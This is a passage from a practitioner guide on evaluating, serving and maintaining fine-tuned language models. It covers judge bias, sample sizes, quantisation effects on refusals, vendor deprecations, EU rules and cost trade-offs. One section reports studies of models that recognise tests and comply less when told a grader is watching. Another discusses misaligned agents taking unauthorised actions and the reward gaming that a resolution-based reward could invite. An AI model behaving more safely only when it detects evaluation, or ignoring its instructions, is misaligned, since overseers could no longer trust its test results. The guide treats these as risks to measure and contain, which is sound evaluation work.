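The correction fails if the judge errs at different rates on the two models. Suppose neither model gives any harmful answers, but the judge's specificity falls from 98.9% to 96% on the tuned model because its writing is odder. The judge then flags 4% of the tuned model's answers instead of 1.1%, and correcting with the old specificity gives a harmful-response rate of 3.5% when the true rate is zero. This risk is realistic. When Cao and colleagues had two judges label the same answers, the judges agreed on 98.7%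 of answers from a set of mostly adapter-tuned models, but on 93.3% of answers from fully fine-tuned models, whose answers were less fluent.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where this problem reversed the result. On biology questions, a Gemma model was 4.8 points more accurate than a Qwen model, but the raw scores from one judge put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened the apparent gap to 33 points. Human raters therefore need to label answers from both the original and the tuned model.

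Even then, the correction is imprecise. In an example from Lee and colleagues, 200 labelled answers leave an uncertainty range of about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to tell 2% from 4%. When harmful answers are rare, it is better for people to read every flagged answer. If the judge flags 23 answers from the original model and 46 from the tuned one, reading all 69 at two minutes each takes about two and a half hours. People should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, to find out what it misses.

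Some subjects need more human review than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that LLM judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit material such as violence. A team tuning a financial assistant should have someone with financial expertise check its answers.

### How many prompts

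A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 prompts and no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. An agent with a 1% failure rate that handles 10,000 tasks a month would still fail 100 times. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

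Comparing two models takes more prompts than most people expect. To detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, each model needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance (the power) of detecting one that does. For a rise from 2% to 4%, this is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts.

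| Original rate | Tuned rate | Independent prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 12% | 250 |

With only 200 prompts, a team would detect a rise from 2% to 4% about one time in five, so finding no significant change would be very weak evidence of safety. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts are enough to reliably detect a rise in wrong refusals from 5% to 12%, but not from 5% to 10%, so the team also needs to test with the product's own prompts.

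Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because the team can look only at prompts where the results differ. In the best case, the tuned model fails on every prompt the original failed on, plus some new ones, and about 390 prompts are enough to detect the rise from 2% to 4%. The team needs more if the models fail on different prompts, so planning for 1,140 is safer.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. If training changed nothing, seven independent tests of this kind would show at least one apparent decline about one time in six. The team should repeat a borderline failure on new prompts and accept the second result, whether it is a pass or a fail.

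These calculations treat the prompts as a random sample of the requests that users might send. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is what matters for a release, but it is more uncertain because the estimate depends on which questions were in the test.

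### Repeated answers

A model can refuse a request once and comply the next time because it usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the answers did not all get the same verdict (refusal, partial compliance or compliance). A single answer from a Llama model matched the overall verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends testing each prompt once at temperature 0, three times at low temperatures and more often at higher ones.

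Sampling more answers per prompt helps much more with finding dangerous prompts than with estimating the average rate of unsafe answers. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave a Qwen model 5,694 prompts and collected 5 answers to each, then 150. The share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

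Many failures stay hidden because a few attempts per prompt often miss them. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 5% of the time will produce none in five attempts 77% of the time, and it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Broadwater and Broadwater found a way to avoid testing every prompt that many times. Among prompts with no failures in the first five answers, they selected the 10% most similar to prompts that had already failed. These contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random 10%.

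Repeated answers are no substitute for new prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If m answers to each prompt have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth about this many independent answers:

effective number = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, ten answers to each of 100 prompts estimate an average rate only about as precisely as 180 independent answers would. A team with a fixed budget should therefore use more prompts, with fewer answers to each, when comparing average rates, and keep repeated sampling for requests where a single harmful answer would be serious.

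### Repeated training runs

The random seed for training sets details such as the order of the examples, and it can change the safety result. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of a small Llama model on Dolly with identical settings except the seed. After four passes through the data, one copy complied with 73% of unsafe requests and another with 82%.

To find out whether one finished model is safe, a team needs to test only that model, not versions trained with other seeds. But a single training run of each isn't enough to show whether a new dataset or protection is better than the old one. Suppose results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 5.7 points, so an apparent improvement of 5 points could easily be luck. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

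If a team tests many versions and picks the one with the fewest harmful answers, part of that low score is luck. The team should retest the chosen version on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when a prompt resembles a test, its test scores can make it look safer than it is. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models to tell test conversations from real ones. Twenty-four did better than chance, though none did as well as people. Models with 2 billion weights or fewer scored close to chance.

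The researchers then gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. A test that has the same effect will underestimate how often the model complies in real use. The effect varied widely, with introductions lowering a model's compliance by as much as 44 points.

Telling models that the situation was real lowered compliance even further than mentioning a grader did, to 12.2%, so any reminder that the answer matters may make a model more careful. The drop after mentioning a grader is therefore not clear evidence that models deliberately hide bad behaviour from testers. A simple keyword search missed nearly all of the change that a language-model judge found, putting compliance at 17.9% without the mention of a grader and 17.4% with it.

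Much of the models' ability to recognise tests came from the format of the prompts. When the researchers used prompts in which a test-like layout no longer indicated a real test, some models that had seemed able to spot tests did no better than chance. Teams can make a test harder to recognise by writing harmful requests the way their users write, with the same typing errors and background detail, and by removing headings and answer instructions that the product wouldn't include. They can also run the same requests with and without a sentence saying that this is a test. If the harmful-response rates differ, it is safer to base a release decision on the higher one. If the rates are the same, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests.

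## Serving and maintaining a tuned model

Training a narrow model can take less than an hour, but the team may have to serve it for years. The team has to decide how tasks will share GPUs and what numerical precision to use for the weights, then respond when the inputs, the vendor's plans or the law change.

### Many adapters on one server

Merging a low-rank adapter into the base model adds no work per token, but that copy of the model can do only one task. If the adapter stays separate, the server calculates the base model's output and adds a small correction from the adapter chosen for that request. One base model can then handle many tasks, even in the same batch.

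The memory needed is the size of the base model plus the size of all the adapters, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) sets out. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public adapters and found a median rank of 16. The median adapter for an 8-billion-weight model takes up about 84 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. For 50 tasks, the two options need:

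- **50 full copies:** 50 × 16 GB = 800 GB
- **One copy with 50 adapters:** 16 GB + 50 × 0.084 GB = 20.2 GB

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, some of which is used for requests in progress. With four full copies on each GPU, the team needs 13 GPUs, which cost about $26,000 a month at $2.74 an hour each. The shared version fits on one GPU and costs about $2,000 a month, as long as one GPU can handle the traffic.

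Serving many adapters from one shared base model slows the server more than the added operations alone would. A rank-16 adapter adds less than 1% to the operations for a large matrix, but the GPU has to run many small calculations in place of a few big ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the delay in *LoRazor* with 256 simultaneous requests. As the number of adapters in use rose from 8 to 128, the time per token rose from 22 to 49 milliseconds for a 3-billion-weight Llama model and from 36 to 80 milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model.

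Part of the delay is avoidable. The researchers used vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, which gives every adapter enough GPU work for the whole batch. An adapter with 10 requests might need one block of work but get 16. Removing the unneeded blocks cut the time spent on adapters by 28%. The researchers also tried switching adapters off partway through an answer, which raised the number of requests served by up to three times but lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Kliukovkin notes that the gain was only 4% to 12% with four adapters, so a team with a few tasks would gain little.

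Published speed-ups are a poor guide to choosing a serving system. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems and found claimed gains over vLLM ranging from a few percent to 58-fold, but "vLLM" referred to at least five different set-ups, including some that loaded a separate merged model for each task. A team should therefore time the candidate systems on its own mix of requests. The test should include any long documents that several tasks share, because a server generally can't process a document with one adapter and reuse the result for another.

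### Merged adapters, separate models and routing

Merging makes sense for a task busy enough to fill a GPU. Traffic is often very uneven. Kliukovkin cites data from one company where five of more than a thousand adapters received over 70% of requests. Such a company could give its busiest tasks their own merged copies and leave the rest on a shared model.

Separate models take the most memory, but the team can upgrade each one on its own schedule. Adapters that share a base model are each trained to adjust that model's particular weights, so replacing the base means retraining and retesting all 50 adapters.

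Routing combines a small tuned model with a large general one. In the version that *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) describes, the small model handles every request first, and the system passes a request to the large model only if the small one's confidence is low. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) gives the cost per request, taking the small model's cost as 1:

cost = 1 + ρ · r

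Here ρ is the large model's cost relative to the small one's, and r is the share of requests passed on to the large model. If running the small model on every request costs 1 unit, then at the hundredfold difference Airbnb found at high volume, passing on 10% of requests brings the total to 11 units, compared with 100 for using the large model alone. Each further percentage point passed on adds 1 unit.

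Accuracy depends on which requests the router sends to the large model. Suppose the small model gets 900 of 1,000 requests right and the large model gets 950. Sending a random 100 to the large model would give about 905 correct answers. If the router instead sends the 100 the small model is least confident about, those include 50 of its errors, and the large model gets 80 of the 100 right, the total rises to 930. A router is worth keeping only if it beats random selection at the same cost.

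Routing also adds upkeep. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) points out that new models can make a routing setup outdated within months. The team also has to test two models for safety instead of one. A confident answer is not necessarily safe, since a model that no longer refuses harmful requests may answer them very confidently.

### Quantisation and capability

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A common 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the values are 0.05 apart, so 0.12 rounds to 0.10. The method also stores each group's spacing and starting point, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight.

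Quantizing an 8-billion-weight model from 16 bits per weight to about 4.5 shrinks it from 16 gigabytes to 4.5. Adding 50 adapters kept at 16 bits brings the total to about 9 gigabytes. The GPU reads all the weights to generate each token, so shrinking them raises an H100's upper limit for a single user from about 210 tokens a second to 740. The gain is smaller in large batches, where calculation takes up more of the time.

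The loss of capability is usually small on average but uneven:

- *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. School maths fell from 85.8% to 82.0%, and general knowledge from 57.7% to 56.4%. Each test had only 200 questions.
- *QUASAR* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to cope with the same format. Its average on nine tests fell from 68.6% to 67.6%, but instruction following fell from 84.8% to 81.2%.
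- *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a loss of 0.74 points on three tests for a model with 375 billion weights. The loss disappeared when the model kept its 4-bit weights but used more bits for its intermediate calculations.

### Quantisation and safety

Quantising a model can make it refuse fewer harmful requests even when its quality doesn't drop. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of the combinations, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

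The formats whose names begin with Q come from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. AWQ and GPTQ are other quantization methods. The last two columns use different measures of refusal, so their values don't match exactly.

| Format | Nominal bits | Models tested | Quality steady, refusals down at least 10 points | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
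| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model quantized with GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points. The quality scores mostly measured how closely the text resembled reference answers, so a harder capability test might have revealed some of these failures.

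Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization can also make a model refuse more often. On requests disguised to get past refusals, a 4-bit Llama model with 3 billion weights complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. It had become more cautious in general, and also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. On a different test, quantizing a Qwen2.5 model to 4 bits raised its rate of harmful replies from 18.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test, and neither did any of the 8-bit models.

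Kaya then added errors of the same size to the weights in a shuffled order. On average, the shuffled errors had almost no effect on refusals, so the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding. That pattern changes whenever the weights do, so a team that retrains and quantises a model again can't assume the new version will behave like the last one.

The two studies disagree about AWQ. Kadadekar found that it cut the refusal rate of the 3-billion-weight Llama model by 23 points, while Kaya saw no clear shift in an AWQ version of the same model made with different software. A quantised model therefore can't be judged by its quantisation method alone. Starting with 8 bits is sensible, since it halves the memory and neither study found a large change in refusals at that setting. Release tests should run on the quantised model that users will get. They should compare overall rates rather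 than individual answers, because even Kaya's 8-bit models received a different verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts while their overall rates stayed about the same.

### Drift, retraining and rollback

A model that passed its release tests can become less accurate as its inputs change, even if its weights stay the same. Customers ask about new products, and people reword posts that a classifier has blocked. The surest way to detect the decline is to label a random sample of recent requests at regular intervals. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% power, the team needs about 680 labelled requests from each period. At two minutes per request, labelling each period's sample takes about 23 hours.

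Signals that don't need human labels can show when a sample is worth labelling. They include the share of requests the model assigns to each label, its average confidence, the length of its answers, and the shares of requests that it passes to a larger model or that a safety filter blocks. If a classifier that normally flags 3% of posts starts flagging 6%, either the posts have changed or something in the system has broken.

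It is usually safer for the team to retrain the original model on the old and new examples together than to tune the tuned model further. Each extra round of training can weaken the model's abilities and refusals a little more, and a fresh run on a small dataset costs only a few dollars. The team should also add examples of recent failures to the test set and keep those examples out of the training data.

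Every new version or quantised copy of a model needs the full set of capability and safety tests, and the tests need repeating after a major update to the serving software. Each adapter needs its own tests, even though fifty can share a GPU. If the team retrains each of the fifty every three months and spends two and a half hours reading flagged answers each time, the reading alone takes 500 hours a year.

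To be able to roll back to the last version that worked, the team should save the base model, adapter, prompt, quantisation settings and serving software as a single version, since changing any of them can alter the answers. Adapters make the switch quick because, according to Kliukovkin, vLLM and a similar program called SGLang can load and unload them without restarting. The team can send 5% of requests to the new adapter while the old one stays in memory, and switch back if errors or harmful answers exceed a limit it set in advance.

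### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning

A tuned closed model depends heavily on its vendor, as OpenAI's customers found out in 2026. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations* with later changes reported in Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
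| 2 July 2026 | Nor can those that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 15 December 2026 | Remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 base models close, along with their mini versions |

OpenAI originally planned to stop accepting new training jobs on 6 January 2027. Digital Matters reports that OpenAI later moved the date three weeks earlier, so even a published schedule may change.

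Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 should therefore stop working on 14 January, though Digital Matters advises customers to confirm this. A project that needs seven months to pay for itself would have had to launch by mid-June 2026. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers won't be able to tune it, so they will have to rely on prompting or move to another provider.

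OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. For preview models, it may give only two weeks. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. The company also scheduled its evaluation platform to close on 30 November 2026, so some teams would have had to move their tests just when they needed them to compare replacement models. Training examples, test sets and past results are therefore safest in the team's own storage.

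### Hosting open weights

Services built on open-weight models retire them too. Thinking Machines used Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-32B in its distillation example, but by June 2026 its training service no longer offered either. The company moved its published recipes to newer Qwen3.5 models. This is a much smaller problem than OpenAI's withdrawal, because anyone can still download the Qwen3 weights and train them elsewhere. A team that uses such a service should check that it can download its tuned weights too.

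A team that hosts the weights itself decides when to upgrade, but it has to restrict access to the weights and install security updates. Its software can also fall out of support. Kliukovkin found that the developers of S-LoRA, an influential system for serving adapters, had archived it and had not changed it since January 2024. The team can keep using unsupported software, but newly found flaws may go unfixed.

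Paying a hosting company to run an open-weight model is a reasonable compromise. The company does most of the daily work, and the team can take the weights elsewhere if the service closes or raises its prices.

### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

Most language models that a team would tune count as general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires the provider of such a model to document it, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that modifies the model can become a provider itself.

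According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines behind this rule aren't legally binding. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the one-third figure as a presumption, with each case judged on whether the model has changed significantly.

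Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold. The earlier estimate of 1.26 million H100 hours to pre-train Qwen3-8B corresponds to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts the threshold, a third of that, at 5.7 × 10²³. The half-hour fine-tuning run used 7.2 × 10¹⁷, about 800,000 times less. Even 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, on H100s running at peak speed, would use only about a ninth of the threshold.

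Some developers don't publish their training compute. For general-purpose models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a figure to use instead, one-third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the figure is one-third of 10²⁵. The lower figure is about 46,000 times the compute used in the half-hour run.

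Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the EU amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect in 2028. The Act also regulates AI systems separately, according to the risk they pose, so a company far below the compute threshold can still have duties because of what its product does.

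## Weighing the options for three example tasks

Once a team has measured several options, it still has to choose between them. A single combined score is a poor way to do this, because a large saving can hide an unacceptable fault. A four-step procedure avoids the problem:

1. **Apply the hard limits.** Discard any option that answers too slowly, sends data where it mustn't go, falls below the minimum task score or exceeds the maximum harmful-response rate.
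2. **Discard options that another beats on every count.** If model A is more accurate, cheaper, easier to run and safer than model B, no set of priorities favours B. Treat differences that could be due to chance as ties.
3. **Cost the rest.** Add up serving, upkeep, a monthly share of the cost of building the model, and the cost of ordinary errors.
4. **Change the assumptions.** Repeat the sum with other prices and volumes to see whether the choice changes.

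The list of candidates should include a vendor's small models as well as its best one. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that a single vendor's models differ in price by a factor of 10 to 100, while the cheaper ones often do equally well on easy requests.

The result of step 2 depends on which factors the team counts. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tuned encoders, which are small models that read a text and return only a label. On four public datasets, the encoders matched or beat the larger models' F1 at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and response time. The comparison covered quality, speed and cost but not safety, so a team could not have used it to rule out an unsafe model.

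Step 4 matters because hosted prices can fall quickly and hosted models can disappear. *Off the frontier API*, a practitioner's blog post from June 2026, gives the overnight removal of Anthropic's Claude Fable as an example.

### Should misalignment have a price?

The procedure treats harmful behaviour as a limit. The alternative is to give it a price and add it to the other costs:

total cost = money spent + requests × probability of harm × cost of the harm

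The best argument for putting a price on incidents is that every choice implies one anyway. If a team rejects an option that would save $100,000 a year and cause one extra incident, it has valued avoiding that incident at $100,000 or more. Writing the figure down lets other people challenge it. A limit also separates models that are nearly the same and ignores larger differences. Under a 1% limit, a model at 0.99% passes and one at 1.01% fails, while a model at 0.1% is treated the same as one at 0.99%.

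*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly argues that developers of the most capable models should derive their misuse thresholds from expected harm, using an explicit model of how the harm would happen. But it reports important uncertainties in its numbers for cyberattacks and says that key estimates for biological risks are missing.

Those uncertainties are the main argument against putting a price on misalignment risk. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 tasks a month. The team thinks that between 0.001% and 0.1% of tasks will end in a serious unauthorised action, and that each such action will cost between $1,000 and $1 million. The expected monthly cost is then between $20 and $2 million. If the measured costs of two options differ by only a few hundred dollars a month, the comparison depends almost entirely on the guess about misalignment.

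*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) runs into the same difficulty on a far larger scale when it calculates how much risk of extinction from misaligned AI a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer is about 0.0028% under one assumption about how strongly people dislike risk, and much higher if they dislike it less. A company faces smaller stakes, but its answer would depend just as heavily on assumptions it can't check. The trade-off may also be unfair, because the company keeps the savings while its customers may suffer the harm.

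Choosing a limit still involves guesswork. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) points out that any safeguard that blocks actions based on predicted harm has to trade false alarms against rare catastrophes, and calls this a value judgement that nobody can settle in advance. A team may also be unable to check whether a model meets a very low limit, since that can take thousands of tests.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well a team can estimate the harm. Wrong labels and mistaken refusals are frequent and each does fairly little harm, so the team can count them and put a value on them. Severe harm is rare and hard to value, so setting a limit on it is safer. A rough estimate of expected harm still helps the team decide how strict that limit should be.

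### Capping the harm

A team that can't estimate how likely a model is to misbehave can still limit the damage it could do. A classifier that can only return one of six labels can't write instructions for a weapon, and an assistant with read-only access to documents can't delete them. For an agent that issues refunds, a separate program could reject any refund above $50 and stop all refunds once the day's total reaches $1,000.

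Such caps also make the expected cost easier to estimate. If refunds are the only harm the agent can do, and staff check the records every three days, one incident can cost at most $3,000. In the earlier example, the top of the range for expected cost falls from $2 million to $6,000 a month, even though the team has learned nothing new about the model.

The caps have to be enforced outside the model, because a misaligned model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. Even with the caps in place, a classifier can be wrong more often about one group of people than another, an assistant can give persuasive bad advice, and a busy employee may approve whatever an agent proposes.

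This is an inference from how such systems work, not a measured result. None of the product teams discussed below gave a misaligned model narrow permissions and measured the resulting damage.

### The assumptions for the three tasks

The examples use GPUs that cost $1,600 a month each. The classifier has two in case one fails, and the other tasks have one each. A tuned model costs $100,000 to build, or about $4,170 a month over two years. Upkeep costs $3,500 a month for a tuned model and an assumed $1,500 for an untuned one that the team hosts itself. A hosted general model costs an assumed 0.15 cents per label, 0.9 cents per written answer and 20 cents per agent task.

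| | Classifier | Document assistant | Agent that changes records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly volume | 86.4 million labels (2,000 a minute) | 20,000 answers | 2,000 tasks |
| Hard limits | Answers within 200 milliseconds; F1 of at least 0.85 | Documents stay on servers the company controls; 90% of answers correct | 95% of tasks completed; no serious unauthorised action in 3,000 test tasks |
| Hosted general model | $129,600, but too slow | $180, but breaks the privacy limit | $400 |
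| Hosted decision model | $3,460 | Can't write answers | Can't use tools |
| Own untuned model | $4,700, but too inaccurate | $3,100 | $3,100 |
| Own tuned model | $10,900 | $9,300 | $9,300 |
| Choice | Decision model or tuned model, depending on the cost of an error | Untuned model with retrieval | Hosted model with narrow permissions |

### A high-volume classifier

Airbnb's measurements suggest that hosted general models would exceed the time limit and that an untuned small model would fall below the quality limit. That leaves a tuned model and a hosted decision model at $0.04 per 1,000 labels. If the decision model's F1 is below 0.85, only the tuned model is left.

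If both pass, the choice depends on whether the tuned model's extra accuracy is worth about $7,400 more a month. If it gets one more label right in every 1,000, it avoids 86,400 errors a month. It is then the better choice if an average error costs more than about 9 cents. A wrongly blocked listing could easily cost more than that, while a misfiled internal message might not.

Request volume can change which model is the better choice. At 200 requests a minute, the tuned model avoids only 8,640 errors, so each error would have to cost about $1.20 for it to break even. Above roughly 6,300 requests a minute, the tuned model is cheaper even before counting errors, provided two GPUs can handle the traffic. If the decision model's price halved, the break-even cost per error at the original volume would rise only to about 11 cents.

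The most important safety limit here is on the model's error rates for different groups of users, which an average F1 can hide.

### An assistant for company documents

The privacy limit determines the choice in this case. If the documents could go to a vendor, a vendor-hosted model with retrieval would cost $180 a month, and self-hosting would be cheaper only above about 344,000 questions a month. That is 17 times the assumed volume, so no likely change in price or traffic would make self-hosting the cheaper option.

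Because the documents must stay inside the company, the best starting point is an untuned open-weight model with retrieval. Tuning it would add about $6,200 a month, or 31 cents an answer. At $50 an hour, that equals 22 seconds of an employee's time, so a modest improvement could cover the cost. But the team should first try a larger untuned model, which would need a second GPU costing only 8 cents an answer, or 6 seconds of an employee's time. Training on the documents themselves is a weak option, since Thinking Machines' company assistant still answered fewer than half of its questions correctly.

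The assistant should see only documents the person asking is allowed to open, and should quote the passages it used so people can check them. It does not need the ability to send messages or edit files.

### A low-volume agent

Training would save only $400 a month even if the tuned model cost nothing to run. At the assumed costs, the volume would have to rise 23-fold, to about 46,000 tasks a month, before a tuned model became cheaper. The team should consider training only if no hosted model meets the limits.

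Safety work costs more than serving. Running 3,000 test tasks costs $600, and the team has to repeat them whenever it changes the model. Even if the model passed every test, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%, or two serious failures a month. Having a person spend two minutes approving each of the riskiest 10% of tasks would add about $330 a month, nearly doubling the running cost. That is still small compared with the damage one bad action could do.

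The agent should also have limits on what it can change, and the system should keep a copy of each record so staff can undo mistakes. These controls still work if the vendor replaces the model.

### Reports from product teams

Several teams published results in 2026 from tuning or distilling a model for a product. The results mostly confirm that a narrow model can be good and cheap to serve, but the teams measured safety much less thoroughly than cost and quality.

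*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) shows how the choice between a price and a limit can decide the outcome. Phoebe, a company that serves home-care agencies, uses a model to decide which caregivers to contact about an open shift. The team first developed the behaviour by prompting GPT-5.4-nano, where a one-line change could raise the number of approved candidates from 2 to 40 out of 49. It then tuned Qwen3-8B on 11,621 recorded decisions.

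Serving the hosted model cost $1.90 to $7.70 per 1,000 decisions, while the tuned model would cost an estimated $0.19 to $0.38 on a fully used GPU. The tuned model was also 2.5 times faster and matched a professional scheduler's labels slightly more often (88.8% against 86.6%). But it approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the hosted model. A comparison that weighted all errors equally would favour the tuned model, but a 20% limit on wrong approvals would rule it out.

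Preply, an online tutoring company, uses a tuned model with 0.8 billion weights to mark which grammar points learners use and whether they use them correctly. Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026), in *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, report that the model found 85.2% of the correct annotations on a sample of ordinary traffic, while GPT-5.4 found 62.9%. They also report that serving the tuned model cost 6.2% as much as serving GPT-5.4. When the tuned model gives an invalid answer, GPT-5.4 does the annotation instead.

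Most of the quality came from preparing the data. The same small model reached only 44.5% when trained on GPT-5.4's raw annotations. For the final version, the team had GPT-5.4 review its earlier annotations, removed invalid entries with a program and added examples of rare mistakes. Engagement rose by 15.8% in a live trial, but the trial tested the whole grammar feature and did not compare the tuned model with GPT-5.4.

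Both of these students beat their teachers, although *Off the frontier API* says that a distilled model can approach its teacher but never beat it. Preply's student had cleaner data, and Phoebe's probably benefited from averaging out random variation, since GPT-5.4-nano repeated its own recorded decision only 72.7% of the time.

For some products, speed is a better reason to tune than cost. In *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production*, Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026) tuned Mistral-7B to turn plain-language requests into automated workflows. Its median response time was 1.3 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for GPT-4 with retrieval, and quality was similar. The team calls the model cost-effective but doesn't give a cost. One installation needed eight A100 GPUs to handle about 70 requests a minute, which would cost about $8,600 a month at an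 assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour.

The team also added 242 harmful requests to the training data, and the model then flagged all 982 harmful requests in a test. They don't report how the model did without those examples, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A compiler rejects anything that isn't a valid workflow, which blocks most harmful text, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a valid workflow that forwards private emails to a stranger.

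Splitting the work between large and small models can reduce how much data leaves the company. In September 2026, Dey and Kumar tested such a hybrid in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, using 50 questions about loan decisions, such as what would change if a customer had a master's degree. A hosted model chose the tool and filled in a fixed form. A tiny distilled network, which works on tables of data and is not a language model, made the prediction, and a local 3-billion-weight Qwen model wrote the answer.

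The hybrid was about four times faster on a GPU, taking 1.5 seconds instead of 5.9. All of that gain came from replacing the slow prediction model, since the time spent running the language models rose from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Spending on the hosted model fell by half, but this saved only 11 cents per 1,000 questions. A $500 GPU would pay for itself after 4.7 million questions, or 39 years at 10,000 a month. The savings are too small to justify this design at ordinary volumes, though speed and privacy can. Distillation also widened the gap in error rates between racial groups from 0.43 to 0.49, while overall accuracy barely changed.

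After cutting a large bill with its summarising model, Intercom trained a model for Fin, its main customer-service agent. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* says that one large customer's share of resolved conversations rose from 68% to 75%. Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training* gives the company's figures for overall resolution rate as 73.1% for its own model and 71.1% for GPT-5.4, with Intercom's model costing roughly a fifth as much. According to VentureBeat, Intercom used RL with a reward based on whether real conversations ended in a resolution. Such a reward needs care, because a customer who gives up could look like one whose problem is solved. The company's product site, Fin, reports that later versions invent fewer answers, but it doesn't report any tests of refusals or wider misalignment.

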